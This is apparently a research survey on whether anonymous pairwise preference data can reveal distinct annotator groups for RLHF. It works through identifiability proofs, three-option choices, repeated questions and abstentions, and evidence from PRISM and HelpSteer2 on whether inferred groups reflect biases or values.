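The proof assumes linear rewards. Each response has a list of features $\psi(x,y)$, such as its length and its caution, and each person has a list of weights $\beta$, which gives the reward $\beta^\top\psi(x,y)$. If two responses differ in their features by $\delta$, the person picks the first with probability $\sigma(\beta^\top\delta)$. Now suppose that half the population has weights $\beta$ and the other half has $-\beta$. Since $\sigma(-t) = 1-\sigma(t)$, the share of people who pick the first response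 is

$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(\beta^\top\delta) + \tfrac12\,\sigma(-\beta^\top\delta) = \tfrac12 .$$

Annotators' choices split evenly on every pair, whatever $\beta$ is. The data would look the same if half the annotators wanted long answers and half wanted short ones, if they disagreed about caution instead, or if nobody had a preference and everyone chose at random.

Opposite preferences cancel only partly when the groups differ in size. If 60% of people have weights $\beta$ and 40% have $-\beta$, the share that picks the first response is $0.4 + 0.2\,\sigma(\beta^\top\delta)$. A population in which 20% have weights $\beta$ and the other 80% choose at random gives the same formula. So a dataset from people split 60 to 40 over length also fits a population in which only one in five cares about length.

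The logistic function's power series shows what gets lost:

$$\sigma(t) = \frac12 + \frac{t}{4} - \frac{t^3}{48} + \frac{t^5}{480} - \dots$$

Apart from the constant, the power series for the choice probability contains only odd powers of $\beta^\top\delta$. The average probability across people therefore depends on the mean of $\beta^\top\delta$ and the mean of its cube, but not on the mean of its square, which we would need to tell a polarised population from an indifferent one.

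The average is easier to recover. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (2026) proves that one comparison per voter identifies the average voter when preferences are linear. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) proves that anonymous choices cannot reveal which response has the higher average reward when types may have any reward functions. For example, if everyone picks response A over B 60% of the time, the average reward margin is 0.41 in A's favour. If three quarters of people pick A 80% of the time and the rest pick it 1% of the time, the overall rate is still about 60%, but the average margin is 0.11 in B's favour. Linear rewards avoid this problem because choices between responses that barely differ reveal the average weights, which apply to every other pair.

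### Types that are not opposites

Types with exactly opposite preferences are a special case. In *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied two Bradley–Terry types whose members compare items from a fixed list, with each anonymous choice observed separately. They proved that if the list has at least five items, the choice rates almost always determine both types' rewards and shares, leaving open only which type to call the first.

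Counting equations and unknowns makes the number five plausible. With $n$ items, there are $2n-1$ unknowns: $n-1$ reward differences for each of the two types, plus the share of one type. Each of the $n(n-1)/2$ pairs has one observed rate, which gives one equation. Four items give 6 equations for 7 unknowns, while five items give 10 equations for 9. But equations like these can still have several solutions, so counting alone doesn't prove the result. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues use algebraic geometry to show that if one suitable example with five items has a unique solution, almost every other case does too. They checked such an example by computer, then extended the result to longer lists by adding one item at a time.

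"Almost" here means the exceptions have measure zero, so types drawn at random from a continuous distribution have zero probability of being among them. Opposite types are an exception because every reward of one type must exactly mirror the other's.

Two types can be hard to distinguish from one even when they aren't exact mirror images. Suppose half the annotators give the longer response a bonus of 2 per unit of extra length and the other half give it −1.8. Together, they choose the longer response 51.1% of the time when it is one unit longer, as would a single type with a bonus of 0.045. When it is two units longer, the mixture picks it 50.4% of the time and the single type picks it 52.3% of the time. Detecting that difference reliably would take about 3,000 choices at the two-unit gap, and estimating the two bonuses would take many more. The theorem concerns exact choice rates, so it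 doesn't establish how much data an algorithm would need.

It also covers only two types, and Zhang and colleagues leave the case of three or more as an open question. Like Ding and colleagues' method, it needs the same items to appear repeatedly, so a developer would have to link language model responses through shared features and trust that those features are the right ones.

Rankings carry more information than separate binary choices because all the comparisons in one person's ranking come from the same type. The Plackett–Luce model extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to whole rankings. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (2016) shows that under this model, full rankings of four or more items identify two types without exceptions. Shorter rankings identify fewer types. According to *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019), if people report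 their top $l_1$ items or put up to $l_2$ items in order, a mixture of $(l_1+l_2+1)/2$ or more types isn't identifiable.

More precise questions can also compensate for not knowing who gave each answer. *Identifying two piecewise linear additive value functions from anonymous preference information* (2026) proves that two people's preferences can be recovered from their anonymised answers to a finite number of questions. But these questions ask people to identify points where they are exactly indifferent between two options, which is much harder than saying which option they prefer.

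### One choice among three

Chidambaram and colleagues propose a simpler change, which is to show each person three responses and ask for the best. Suppose three responses differ only in length, with features 1, 0 and −1. A person with weight $\beta$ picks the middle one with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta} + e^{-\beta}} .$$

This doesn't change when $\beta$ changes sign, so opposite types no longer cancel.

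| Population | Longest | Middle | Shortest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone indifferent | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Half with weight 1, half with −1 | 38% | 24% | 38% |
| Half with weight 2, half with −2 | 44% | 12% | 44% |

The longest response beats the shortest exactly half the time in all three populations, but the middle response becomes less popular as the population becomes more polarised.

The general result is a 2012 theorem by Fox and colleagues in econometrics, which Chidambaram and colleagues restate for language models. One choice per person identifies the whole distribution of weights, given infinitely many people and four conditions:

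- Each choice is among at least three responses.
- The features vary freely in every direction, including by very small amounts.
- People's weights are independent of the features of the responses they see.
- The distribution's moments do not grow too fast, a condition that normal and uniform distributions meet.

The second condition fails if longer responses in the dataset are always more cautious, because nobody can then tell a preference for length from a preference for caution. The third condition is stricter than EM-DPO's assumption about prompts, because it also fails if a chatbot adapts its answers to the user.

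The theorem also depends on the linear reward and the logistic choice rule. In the example above, everybody might avoid the middle response because it is badly written. If quality isn't among the features, the method would misclassify this shared dislike as polarisation over length.

### More than one choice per person

The other approach is to link several binary choices by the same person. Chidambaram and colleagues show that if a person's comparisons vary in as many independent directions as there are features, their choice probabilities determine their weight on each feature. Suppose someone picks a response that is one unit longer than an otherwise identical one 73% of the time. The log-odds are 1, so their weight on length is 1. If they pick a response that is one unit longer and one unit more cautious 27% of the time, the log-odds are −1, so their weight on caution is −2.

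A single choice doesn't reveal a probability, so in practice each direction requires many choices. Chidambaram and colleagues note that the number of choices has to grow with the reward model's parameter count, and they regard it as close to infinite for realistic models.

Recovering the distribution of types takes much less data per person than recovering each person's weights. Suppose the population splits evenly between weights of 2 and −2 on length, and each person compares two pairs in which one response is a unit longer. Then 79% of people will choose the longer response both times or the shorter one both times, compared with 50% if everyone were indifferent to length. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* proves that, under linear preferences, the whole distribution can be identified from two comparisons per voter, or from one if voters also grade the strength of their preference.

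The opposite-types proof covers only one binary choice per person, but Chidambaram and colleagues write as though it ruled out identification from any finite number. Their survey experiment gave the algorithm 32 choices per user, so the proof doesn't apply to that experiment.

### The personality experiment

Chidambaram and colleagues tested the benefit of offering three options on a simulated population that included two opposite personalities. They used 990 short self-descriptions, such as "act wild and crazy", each scored −1, 0 or 1 on one of five personality traits. Personality P1 was open, extraverted and emotionally stable, P2 had exactly the opposite weights, and P3 valued conscientiousness and agreeableness. Each user chose once, from either two or three descriptions.

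| Accuracy | P1 (30% of users) | P2 (30%) | P3 (40%) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 0.532 | 0.512 | 0.666 | 0.580 |
| EM-DPO, two options | 0.515 | 0.550 | 0.651 | 0.580 |
| EM-DPO, three options | 0.584 | 0.584 | 0.634 | 0.604 |
| Known types | 0.760 | 0.773 | 0.710 | 0.744 |

The results for two options closely match the theory. P1 and P2 cancel out, so the data look as if 40% of users were P3 and the rest chose at random. EM-DPO was fairly accurate for P3 but little better than guessing for the other two, and on average it did no better than a single model.

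Adding a third option raised accuracy by 6.9 points for P1 and 3.4 for P2, but lowered it by 1.7 for P3. On average, this closed only about a seventh of the gap between EM-DPO with two options and the models that knew the types. Those models also trained on a large amount of data, so not all of the remaining gap comes from failing to infer types. Identification guarantees a unique answer in the limit of infinite data, and an algorithm with one choice per user is far from that limit.

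Some of the gain may come from having more information per user rather than from identification, since picking the best of three shows that one option beat two others. The simpler K-means method from the survey experiment also improved with three options, by 0.7 to 1.6 points per personality. A fairer test would give the binary method more users to compensate for getting less information from each. The experiment also doesn't meet the theorem's requirement that features vary continuously, because these scores take only three values.

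### What a single question can reveal

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, drop the linear reward and consider one question at a time. They also allow for people who have no preference between the responses. A person's lean $m$ is the probability that they prefer the first response minus the probability that they prefer the second, and $a$ is the probability that they have no preference. Three quantities describe the population:

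- $\mu$, the average lean.
- $\tau$, the variance of the lean from person to person, which measures persistent disagreement.
- $\alpha$, the average probability of having no preference.

If the interface forces a choice, people without a preference toss a fair coin. The share of people who choose the first response is then $(1+\mu)/2$, so anonymous choices determine $\mu$. They say nothing more about $\tau$ and $\alpha$ than that

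$$0 \le \alpha \le 1-|\mu|, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le 1-\alpha-\mu^2 .$$

These limits hold because a person who has no preference with probability $a$ can't lean either way by more than $1-a$. Saravanan and colleagues prove that every combination inside the limits is possible, so the limits can't be tightened without further assumptions.

Suppose 70% of people choose the first response. Then $\mu = 0.4$, $\alpha$ can be anything up to 0.6, and $\tau$ can be anything up to $0.84-\alpha$. All four of these populations fit:

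| Population | $\tau$ | $\alpha$ | Two people disagree | One person asked twice disagrees | Would abstain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone prefers the first response 70% of the time | 0 | 0 | 42% | 42% | 0% |
| 70% always prefer the first, 30% always the second | 0.84 | 0 | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| 40% always prefer the first, 60% never have a preference | 0.24 | 0.6 | 42% | 30% | 60% |
| Everyone prefers the first 40% of the time and otherwise has no preference | 0 | 0.6 | 42% | 42% | 60% |

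A developer might want to average out the noise in the first population, personalise for the second, and write a clearer question for the fourth. If two populations produce the same anonymous choices but call for different actions, any rule based on those choices alone must choose the wrong action at least half the time in one of them. Like the limit in Lin and colleagues' theorem on spurious features, this one comes from the data, and a better algorithm cannot remove it.

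### Asking the same person twice

Repeating a question to the same person reveals $\tau$. Two different people disagree with probability $(1-\mu^2)/2$, while one person's two answers disagree with probability $(1-\mu^2-\tau)/2$. The difference is

$$D_{\text{different}} - D_{\text{same}} = \frac{\tau}{2}.$$

If 70% choose the first response, two people disagree 42% of the time. If a person asked twice disagrees with themselves 22% of the time, the difference is 20 points, and $\tau$ is twice that, or 0.40. $\tau$ ranges from 0 to 1 and reaches 1 only when half the population always prefers one response and half always prefers the other. With a 70% majority, its maximum is 0.84.

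Different mixes of types can produce a value of 0.40. For example, two thirds of people might choose the first response 92% of the time and the rest 25%, or three quarters might choose it 88% of the time and the rest 15%. The value also does not determine how many people have no preference, since $\alpha$ could be anywhere from 0 to 0.44.

The test assumes that the two answers are independent once we know the person's type. People who remember their first answer may simply repeat it. If everyone in the first population in the table had a 50% chance of doing so, a person's two answers would differ 21% of the time, and the estimated $\tau$ would be 0.42 when the true value is 0. A delay between the two questions should help, but people can change their minds in the meantime, which lowers the estimate.

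Estimates for a single question are also noisy. If 100 people each answer twice, an observed rate of 22% has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, or about 0.08 on the scale of $\tau$. Few preference datasets have that many annotators per question. A developer could instead average both disagreement rates over many questions, which gives the average persistent disagreement but doesn't show which questions cause it.

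Shirali and colleagues use the same idea to estimate how much rewards vary between types. They prove that a broad class of estimators can't recover this variance from anonymous data, but can if each choice is paired with another by the same person. Their method trains a network on pairs of choices, usually about different questions, to predict the probability that one person makes both. When given the same question twice, the network estimates how often a person would repeat a choice, so nobody has to answer a question twice. The estimate's accuracy depends on the network's predictions for repeated questions, which may not appear in its training data.

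### Letting people abstain

If people can abstain, $\alpha$ can be measured directly as the share who do. The average lean, $\mu$, is still the share choosing the first response minus the share choosing the second. If 55% choose the first, 15% choose the second and 30% abstain, $\mu$ is 0.4 and $\alpha$ is 0.3. But $\tau$ can be anything from 0 to 0.54, because the same 30% of people might abstain every time, or everyone might abstain three times out of ten. Determining all three quantities requires both abstentions and repeated choices from the same people.

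Saravanan and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with three kinds of question: those where the right response was to average out noise, those where it was to personalise, and those where it was to ask for more information. Rules based on forced choices alone did little better than chance at telling them apart. Adding repeats identified the questions that needed personalising, adding abstentions identified those that needed more information, and adding both identified all three kinds. The data came from the same model as the theorems, so the simulations test the algebra and the sample sizes but not whether people behave as the model assumes.

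People without a preference may not choose each response with equal probability. If they tend to pick the longer response, forced choices no longer reveal even the average preference, and repeating the questions will make this habit look like persistent disagreement. An abstain option would reveal such people if they used it, but some annotators may also abstain to save effort.

Abstentions can have different causes too. Someone may find two responses equally good, or may find one kinder and the other more honest and be unable to weigh kindness against honesty. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) found in stylised simulations that letting people report indecision made learning much faster, even without separating these cases, and avoided the distortions that arise when people have to choose.

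### Two coffee drinkers without names

These limits seem to conflict with an earlier success. In *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023) simulated two annotators who compared coffees at different temperatures. One liked iced coffee and made two fifths of the choices, and the other liked hot coffee and made the rest. The data didn't record who made each choice. A single reward model favored lukewarm coffee, which neither annotator liked, but a mixture of two models recovered both annotators' preferences.

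Both coffee drinkers disliked extreme temperatures, so their preferences were not opposites. They agreed on the cooler coffee when both coffees were too hot and on the warmer one when both were too cold. They disagreed on about 44% of pairs. Because their preferences were strong, these pairs split almost exactly 40 to 60. We can infer each annotator's share of the choices from the split, and what each one likes from the temperatures at which agreement turns into disagreement.

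This is consistent with the result from Saravanan and colleagues. They allow a type's responses to different questions to be unrelated, so a 40 to 60 split on one pair of coffees is compatible with any point in their feasible region. Dumoulin and colleagues assumed exactly two types, each following a Bradley–Terry model with one fixed reward for every temperature, so they could use thousands of other pairs to help explain each split. Their assumptions were correct because the simulation generated the choices by the same rules.

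The mixture recovers two reward functions, but we still have to assume that they belong to two different people. A single coffee drinker who made one choice a day, wanting iced coffee on two days out of five and hot coffee on the others, would have produced the same anonymous data. Asking the same person on several days would test the assumption.

The method also failed when Dumoulin and colleagues tried it on sentences, with one simulated annotator who preferred short ones and another who preferred long ones. They don't explain the failure, but their figures suggest a possible cause, which is that the annotators' nearly opposite preferences almost cancelled out in the mixture. The first annotator chose a short sentence over a long one essentially every time and the second did so 5% of the time, so the mixture chose the short one about 53% of the time. It chose short sentences over medium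 ones 60% of the time, and medium ones over long ones 57% of the time.

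## Whether inferred groups reflect biases or values

A developer with enough data and the right assumptions may recover a real group and still not know what to do with it, because one researcher can see the group's choices as bias while another sees them as the values of a neglected minority.

### A minority that wants short answers

Chakraborty and colleagues created such a group in a small experiment on film reviews. Simulated majority annotators supplied 80% of the preference pairs and chose the more positive review in each. The minority supplied the rest and chose the shorter review. A language model trained on a single reward wrote positive reviews but not short ones. The max-min version wrote reviews that were positive and short, which Chakraborty and colleagues present as a fairer result.

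Research on debiasing usually treats length as a nuisance. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests that annotators may unconsciously associate longer responses with better ones. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) calls "longer is better" a spurious heuristic, and presents as an improvement its method's reduction of the correlation between reward and length from 0.533 to 0.468. On this view, the simulated minority looks suspicious because its choices depend on length whatever the review says. A hurried annotator who avoided reading the longer response could make the same choices.

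The two views call for different reward models. If all annotators of the earlier 1,000 pairs want the better response, which is usually longer, upweighting the pairs in which the shorter response wins can correct a bias by removing the length bonus. But if 80% of the annotators like long responses and 20% like short ones, the same upweighting can produce a reward model that is indifferent to length, even though every annotator has a preference about it.

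### What a group tracks and whether the reward should follow it

Whether a group reflects a bias or a value is partly an empirical question and partly a normative one. The empirical question is whether the group's choices track response length, a political outlook, the topics its members asked about, or carelessness. The normative question is whether the reward should follow whatever they track. Data can largely answer the empirical question, but a developer with proof that a group likes short answers still has to decide whether to provide them.

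In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) approaches the normative question by asking what role annotators have. They may apply the designers' judgment to more cases than the designers have time for, in which case the designers can overrule them and treat their disagreements as noise. They may instead supply evidence about a fact or about what a community thinks. Or they may have authority as representatives of the public, which gives the designers a reason to follow their decisions even when the designers disagree with them.

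The appropriate role for annotators depends on the subject. For a medication dosage, Coyne treats annotators as evidence about a fact, so a minority's preference for the wrong dose does not need protecting. For offensive language, they are evidence about community standards, so designers need to know what share of people object. For political controversies, annotators should be representative and have the authority to decide. Designers should mainly decide style, because it has no correct answer and the product is theirs.

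Coyne's example of style is whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, but the argument seems to apply to length too. If so, designers could discount the short-answer group's preferences without wronging anyone. This is less convincing when brevity is more than a matter of taste, as it may be for someone who uses a screen reader or reads English slowly.

The same framework helps explain the assumptions behind a worst-group objective. Ramesh and colleagues defend theirs by saying that no group should be disproportionately disadvantaged, which Coyne reads as an appeal to authority. A developer who applies the objective to inferred annotator types assumes that each type deserves a say. When the groups are instead sets of bias-aligned and bias-conflicting pairs, the objective only helps remove a bias and doesn't represent anyone.

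### What annotators disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) examined real disagreements in MultiPref and in HelpSteer2, a dataset of about 12,000 pairs with three to five annotators each. It counted a pair as diverging if annotators preferred different responses, unless all of them had only slight preferences or none. On this measure, 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged.

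To find out why, they read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes. Three of the researchers then labelled 50 more pairs from each dataset to check their agreement. A pair could have several causes, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt with more than one valid reading | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
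| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of capability | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the responses | 14% | 24% |

Verbosity was the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Zhang, Wang and colleagues note that annotators generally favour longer responses but often disagree about how much detail they want. They estimate that factors such as verbosity, complexity and underspecified prompts influenced over 75% of disagreements, and conclude that most disagreements come from individual tastes rather than annotators' mistakes.

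The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the percentages suggest. With 50 to 100 pairs per dataset, a figure such as 38% has a standard error of 5 to 7 points. More importantly, a reader can see that one answer to a question about necklaces has 356 words and the other has 53, but can't tell whether length decided anyone's choice. Annotators who didn't care about length and chose at random would also disagree about this pair. Asking the same annotators to judge the pair again could separate these explanations.

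Still, a group inferred from data like these is more likely to reflect different tastes in style than deep moral differences. It may also come from an ambiguous prompt. For example, when a user asked a chatbot to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server, one response described the server's virtues in the first person, and the other displayed a command prompt and waited for input. People who prefer the second response may have read the request differently. The chatbot should ask what the user meant, but neither debiasing nor a second reward model would teach it to do so.

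Standard reward models barely reflect such disagreement. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained one on HelpSteer2 to predict annotators' combined scores. On average, it scored the two responses in a pair 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on a winner, 1.34 points apart when different annotators strongly preferred different responses, and 0.86 points apart when most called the pair a tie.

### When annotators disagree with themselves

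*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains more than one observation of each participant. Participants from 75 countries described themselves and their values in a survey, then talked with 21 language models about subjects they chose. They were encouraged to discuss their values and controversial issues. After the opening message, they rated up to four responses from different models on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which recorded a score from 1 to 100 that they didn't see.

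Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched these ratings for cases in which one annotator had judged nearly the same material twice. They found 683 candidate pairs of ratings with very similar prompts. In 136 of them, or 19.9%, the two scores differed by at least 15 points. They then narrowed these down:

| Requirement | Cases left |
|---|---|
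| Similar prompts, scores at least 15 points apart | 136 |
| Identical prompts | 135 |
| Identical responses as well | 65 |
| The same language model as well | 44 |

The scores in the final 44 cases differed by 35 points on average and by as much as 90. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of them as non-attitudes, in which the annotator had no real preference to report. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another 14 were constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems important at the time. One person gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, and may have found it balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four cases looked like confusion about the task, and one looked like a real but unsettled opinion.

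The 44 cases were selected because their scores differed, and the counts leave out identical exchanges that got similar scores, so they don't show that 57% of PRISM's ratings are meaningless. The filter also doesn't require the preceding conversation to match, and a polite reply might deserve a lower score after a useless conversation than after a helpful one. A score can also change when the preference doesn't. An annotator in a generous mood might rate every response 20 points higher, but a preference pair records only the order of the responses, which would stay the same.

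Inconsistency is a bigger problem for inferred groups when it leans in one direction. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings for prompts, Ghafouri and colleagues found that more inconsistent annotators gave lower harm ratings, with a correlation of −0.65. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. An algorithm that groups people by their ratings could therefore put inconsistent annotators in a group that seems to hold permissive values. The scale may explain part of the correlation, since someone who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. If so, removing inconsistent annotators could also remove people who really are permissive.

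People's general principles seem steadier than their individual ratings. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) brought back 530 PRISM participants after two years and showed them what they had written about how an AI should behave. Of these, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences, although it is easy to agree with one's own words. The same participants also talked to four models, then rated and ranked them, and the top-rated model was also ranked first 68.8% of the time. A group defined by a principle its members endorse may therefore be real even if many of their choices don't follow it.

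### Inferred groups compared with demographic groups

One way to check an inferred group is to compare it with demographic data, but many of the demographic differences in PRISM are in what people talk about. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues sorted the opening prompts into 22 topics and tested whether age, gender, region, ethnicity and religion predicted the choice of topic. They found that 11% of the coefficients were significant at a level where chance alone would give about 1%. Older people asked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked more about abortion than people in any other region. A cluster of Americans who ask about abortion could therefore be mistaken for a group with a shared outlook.

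Preferences varied too. Mistral-7B ranked seven places higher among participants in Africa than overall, while LLaMA-7B ranked seven places lower in Asia. These shifts are hard to interpret because even random samples of 100 people produced noticeably different rankings. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues found that personal differences in ratings persisted within groups of nearly identical prompts, such as those from seven religious and seven non-religious people who asked whether God exists. This is the clearest evidence that topics don't explain everything.

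*Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) directly compares inferred groups with demographic ones. One language model reads some of a person's ratings and writes a short description of the values that might explain them. A second model learns to predict the person's other ratings from that description. To form groups, the method searches 100 of these descriptions for the two, four or eight that best predict everyone's ratings when each person is assigned the one that fits them best.

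They tested the groups on people whose ratings were not used in training, and repeated the test over five random splits of the raters. For each dataset, they compared the inferred groups with the single most predictive demographic variable. Two inferred groups predicted toxicity judgments in DICES, a dataset about chatbot safety, better than country did. Four groups predicted hate speech judgments better than religiosity did, and predicted answers to OpinionQA, a survey of Americans' opinions, better than political ideology did.

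The comparison somewhat favours the inferred groups, because the method assigns a new person to a group using some of their ratings on the same task, while demographic groups use none. On OpinionQA, all the demographic variables together also predicted more than the individual value descriptions did.

The inferred groups corresponded to different traits in different datasets. In OpinionQA, one group consisted almost entirely of self-described conservatives and another mostly of liberals, although the algorithm had no access to anyone's ideology. Those groups are therefore unlikely to be noise. In DICES, four groups were spread almost evenly across every demographic category. One group's description mentioned a high tolerance for offensive language, and another's mentioned a strong reaction to overt negativity.

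All the DICES raters judged the same conversations, so differences in topic can't explain these groups. But tolerance could reflect a moral outlook or just a habit of using the lenient end of the scale. The lack of a demographic pattern doesn't help decide between the two, because demographics also didn't predict which annotators in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

### What each test can exclude

A developer with an unexplained group can run several tests, each of which excludes a different mistake.

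| Test | What a pass counts against | What could still be true |
|---|---|---|
| The group reappears with new random seeds and data splits | An accident of the starting point or of a few choices | A stable bias or a difference in topics |
| The group helps predict held-out choices | A group that only fits noise | A consistent bias |
| The group matches a known attribute | A group with no link to anything outside the choices | The attribute predicts topics or habits, not values |
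| Edits to one feature change the group's choices | An effect due only to features that accompany it | People may or may not want the reward to follow it |
| A plain-language description predicts choices on new pairs | A description that fits only the original pairs | A different description may fit equally well |

To test stability, we can infer everyone's group twice, from separate halves of their choices. We then need to compare the agreement between halves with what real groups would produce from that much data. Suppose two real types pick the brief answer 60% and 40% of the time, and we assign people according to which kind of answer they picked more often. With nine choices in each half, close to what PRISM's median annotator would supply, the halves agree for only 61% of people, compared with 50% by chance. With 33 choices in each half, they agree for about 79%. An unstable group may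 therefore be real but have too little data. Splitting by topic is a stricter and more useful test than splitting at random, because a group that appears only in medical conversations may come from the questions its members asked.

Prediction tests need new choices, preferably from new people. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) shows what can go wrong without them. Its method has a language model propose principles that could explain individual choices, then keeps those that best help a language model reconstruct the same choices. The method was applied to two regional groups in PRISM, one that ranked Mistral-7B unusually high and one that ranked Llama-2-7B unusually low. The principles for the first group suggested that it liked concise answers, while many of those for the second group described a preference for more detail.

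Each set of principles worked best for its own group, but Findeis and colleagues had only 30 choices from one group and 80 from the other, so they tested the principles on the same choices they had used to generate them. They had also selected only cases where the first group chose Mistral-7B or the second rejected Llama-2-7B. The first set of principles may therefore explain why anyone would choose Mistral-7B in such cases, rather than what distinguishes people from that region.

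A match between an inferred group and a known attribute is more convincing when the developer names the attribute in advance, because with 20 demographic variables to choose from, one will probably match even an arbitrary group fairly well. The same applies to features of responses. If a group's choices correlate with response length, the developer has learned what to investigate, but the group may be choosing thorough answers, which also tend to be long.

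Editing responses can help show whether a group prefers length or thoroughness. Suppose a group picks the longer response 80% of the time. An editor then cuts padding from the longer responses until they match the shorter ones in length, keeping all the content. If the group still picks the edited responses 75% of the time, it mostly wants the content. If the rate falls to 50%, the group was probably choosing based on length. Members of the group have to judge the edited pairs, because a reward model's judgments would show only what the model has learned. Bharadwaj and colleagues' edits to responses showed that reward models' judgments can differ widely from people's.

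A single edit may also miss part of the problem, because reward models tend to rely on several related features at once. Suppressing one can redirect optimization towards the others (*Reward Bias Substitution*, 2026), so a developer who has ruled out length should also test formatting and confident wording.

Plain-language descriptions can predict labels well on new data. Findeis and colleagues reversed all the labels in a sample of human preferences from AlpacaEval, a benchmark for chatbots, and derived principles from 65 of the reversed pairs. A language model given these principles agreed with 66% of the labels on 65 new pairs, compared with 27% without them. Sorensen and colleagues tested whether their descriptions mean what they appear to mean by asking a language model to match two descriptions to two sets of predicted ratings. It matched them correctly 80% to 96% of the time, depending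 on the dataset, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

The wording of an inferred principle can lead developers to judge it a bias or a value before they have discussed which it is. Findeis and colleagues found that the principle of selecting the "overly lengthy" response matched 57.7% of the PRISM choices to which it applied. A principle of selecting the more thorough response might match about as many, but developers will see a reasonable preference in that wording and a bias in the first. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that several sets of principles may explain the data equally well and that none of them proves what the annotators had in mind.

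One remedy is to show the description to the people it describes. Sorensen and colleagues suggest letting people edit their own profiles, partly because people can choose their values more freely than their demographic group. Someone who picks long answers because they seem thorough might reject a description that calls this a preference for padding. This is the only check discussed here that addresses the normative question, and it isn't possible when the preference pairs are anonymous. It also raises a privacy concern, because people may not want an algorithm to guess at their values and write them down.

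A group can pass all these tests without reflecting either a bias or a distinctive value. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Annotators who consistently applied one meaning or the other would form two stable, predictable and easily described groups. Before attributing the difference to bias or values, the developer should rewrite the instructions and see whether it disappears.

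### Pluralism or noise as the default

When the tests don't settle the matter, a developer has to fall back on some default view of disagreement.

Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Hidden Consensus* for treating disagreement between annotators as a sign that several answers are valid. For example, one person may say Malaysia became independent in 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, and another may say 1963, when Malaya joined with other territories to form Malaysia. They asked 20 Malaysians to judge three responses to each of 107 prompts. Three people judged each prompt, and each could accept as many responses as they liked. For 85 of the prompts, at least two of the three people approved each of two or more responses, so training on a single winner would discard other responses that most of the annotators accepted.

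That figure doesn't by itself show that people were judging from different cultural viewpoints. Participants accepted 65% of all the responses. If they had accepted each one at random at that rate, about 86 prompts would have had more than one response with majority support, almost exactly the number observed. The participants' written reasons are better evidence, since some participants gave coherent local or practical grounds for accepting responses that a single-winner rule would discard. The study also shows that a forced choice can make people who would have accepted either answer appear to disagree.

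PRISM also supports the pluralist case. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues looked for the single model that would suit the most Americans. Participants would choose it only 45% of the time if they saw it next to three others picked at random. When 100 white Americans chose the model instead of a representative sample of 100, the population as a whole seemed to do better, but non-white Americans did worse.

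One reason to treat disagreement as noise is that some of it comes from mistakes or concerns questions of fact. If two people disagree about a dosage, at most one of them is right. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found errors in the responses behind 14% to 24% of disagreements, and annotators can easily miss such errors. The public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out pairs with high disagreement, and some researchers go further by flipping labels they suspect are wrong.

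Ghafouri and colleagues argue more broadly that researchers should establish whether a response expresses any preference before deciding how to represent it. They accept that people can have different values. But surveys have shown since the 1960s that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, and that their answers can change from one occasion to the next. A method that protects minorities may therefore protect a pattern that came from the wording of a question. If someone picks one response in 75% of contexts, however, Ghafouri and colleagues consider that a weak preference and say that training on it can be reasonable.

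Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people are especially likely to construct preferences when a question is unfamiliar or involves values. Disagreement on serious questions can therefore be noise, even though pluralists most want to protect minorities on questions of this kind. A single contested answer is weak evidence of either noise or real disagreement. The evidence for real disagreement is stronger if the same people take the same side across many differently worded questions about, say, religion or personal freedom, because a passing mood or an unusual phrase is unlikely to produce that pattern.

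### The cost of each mistake

If a developer mistakes a value for a bias, correcting for it removes something people wanted. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a 2025 study that tried to reduce length bias in two ways, by balancing the data and by separating length from the rest of the reward. Both methods lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* reports that its method also reduced accuracy on pairs where the longer response won, though it improved accuracy where the shorter one won. *One Bias After Another* (2026) describes overcorrection in reward models trained to have no length bias.

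This mistake may not show up in overall accuracy when it affects a minority, and the people affected may have no way to object because the dataset doesn't record who they are.

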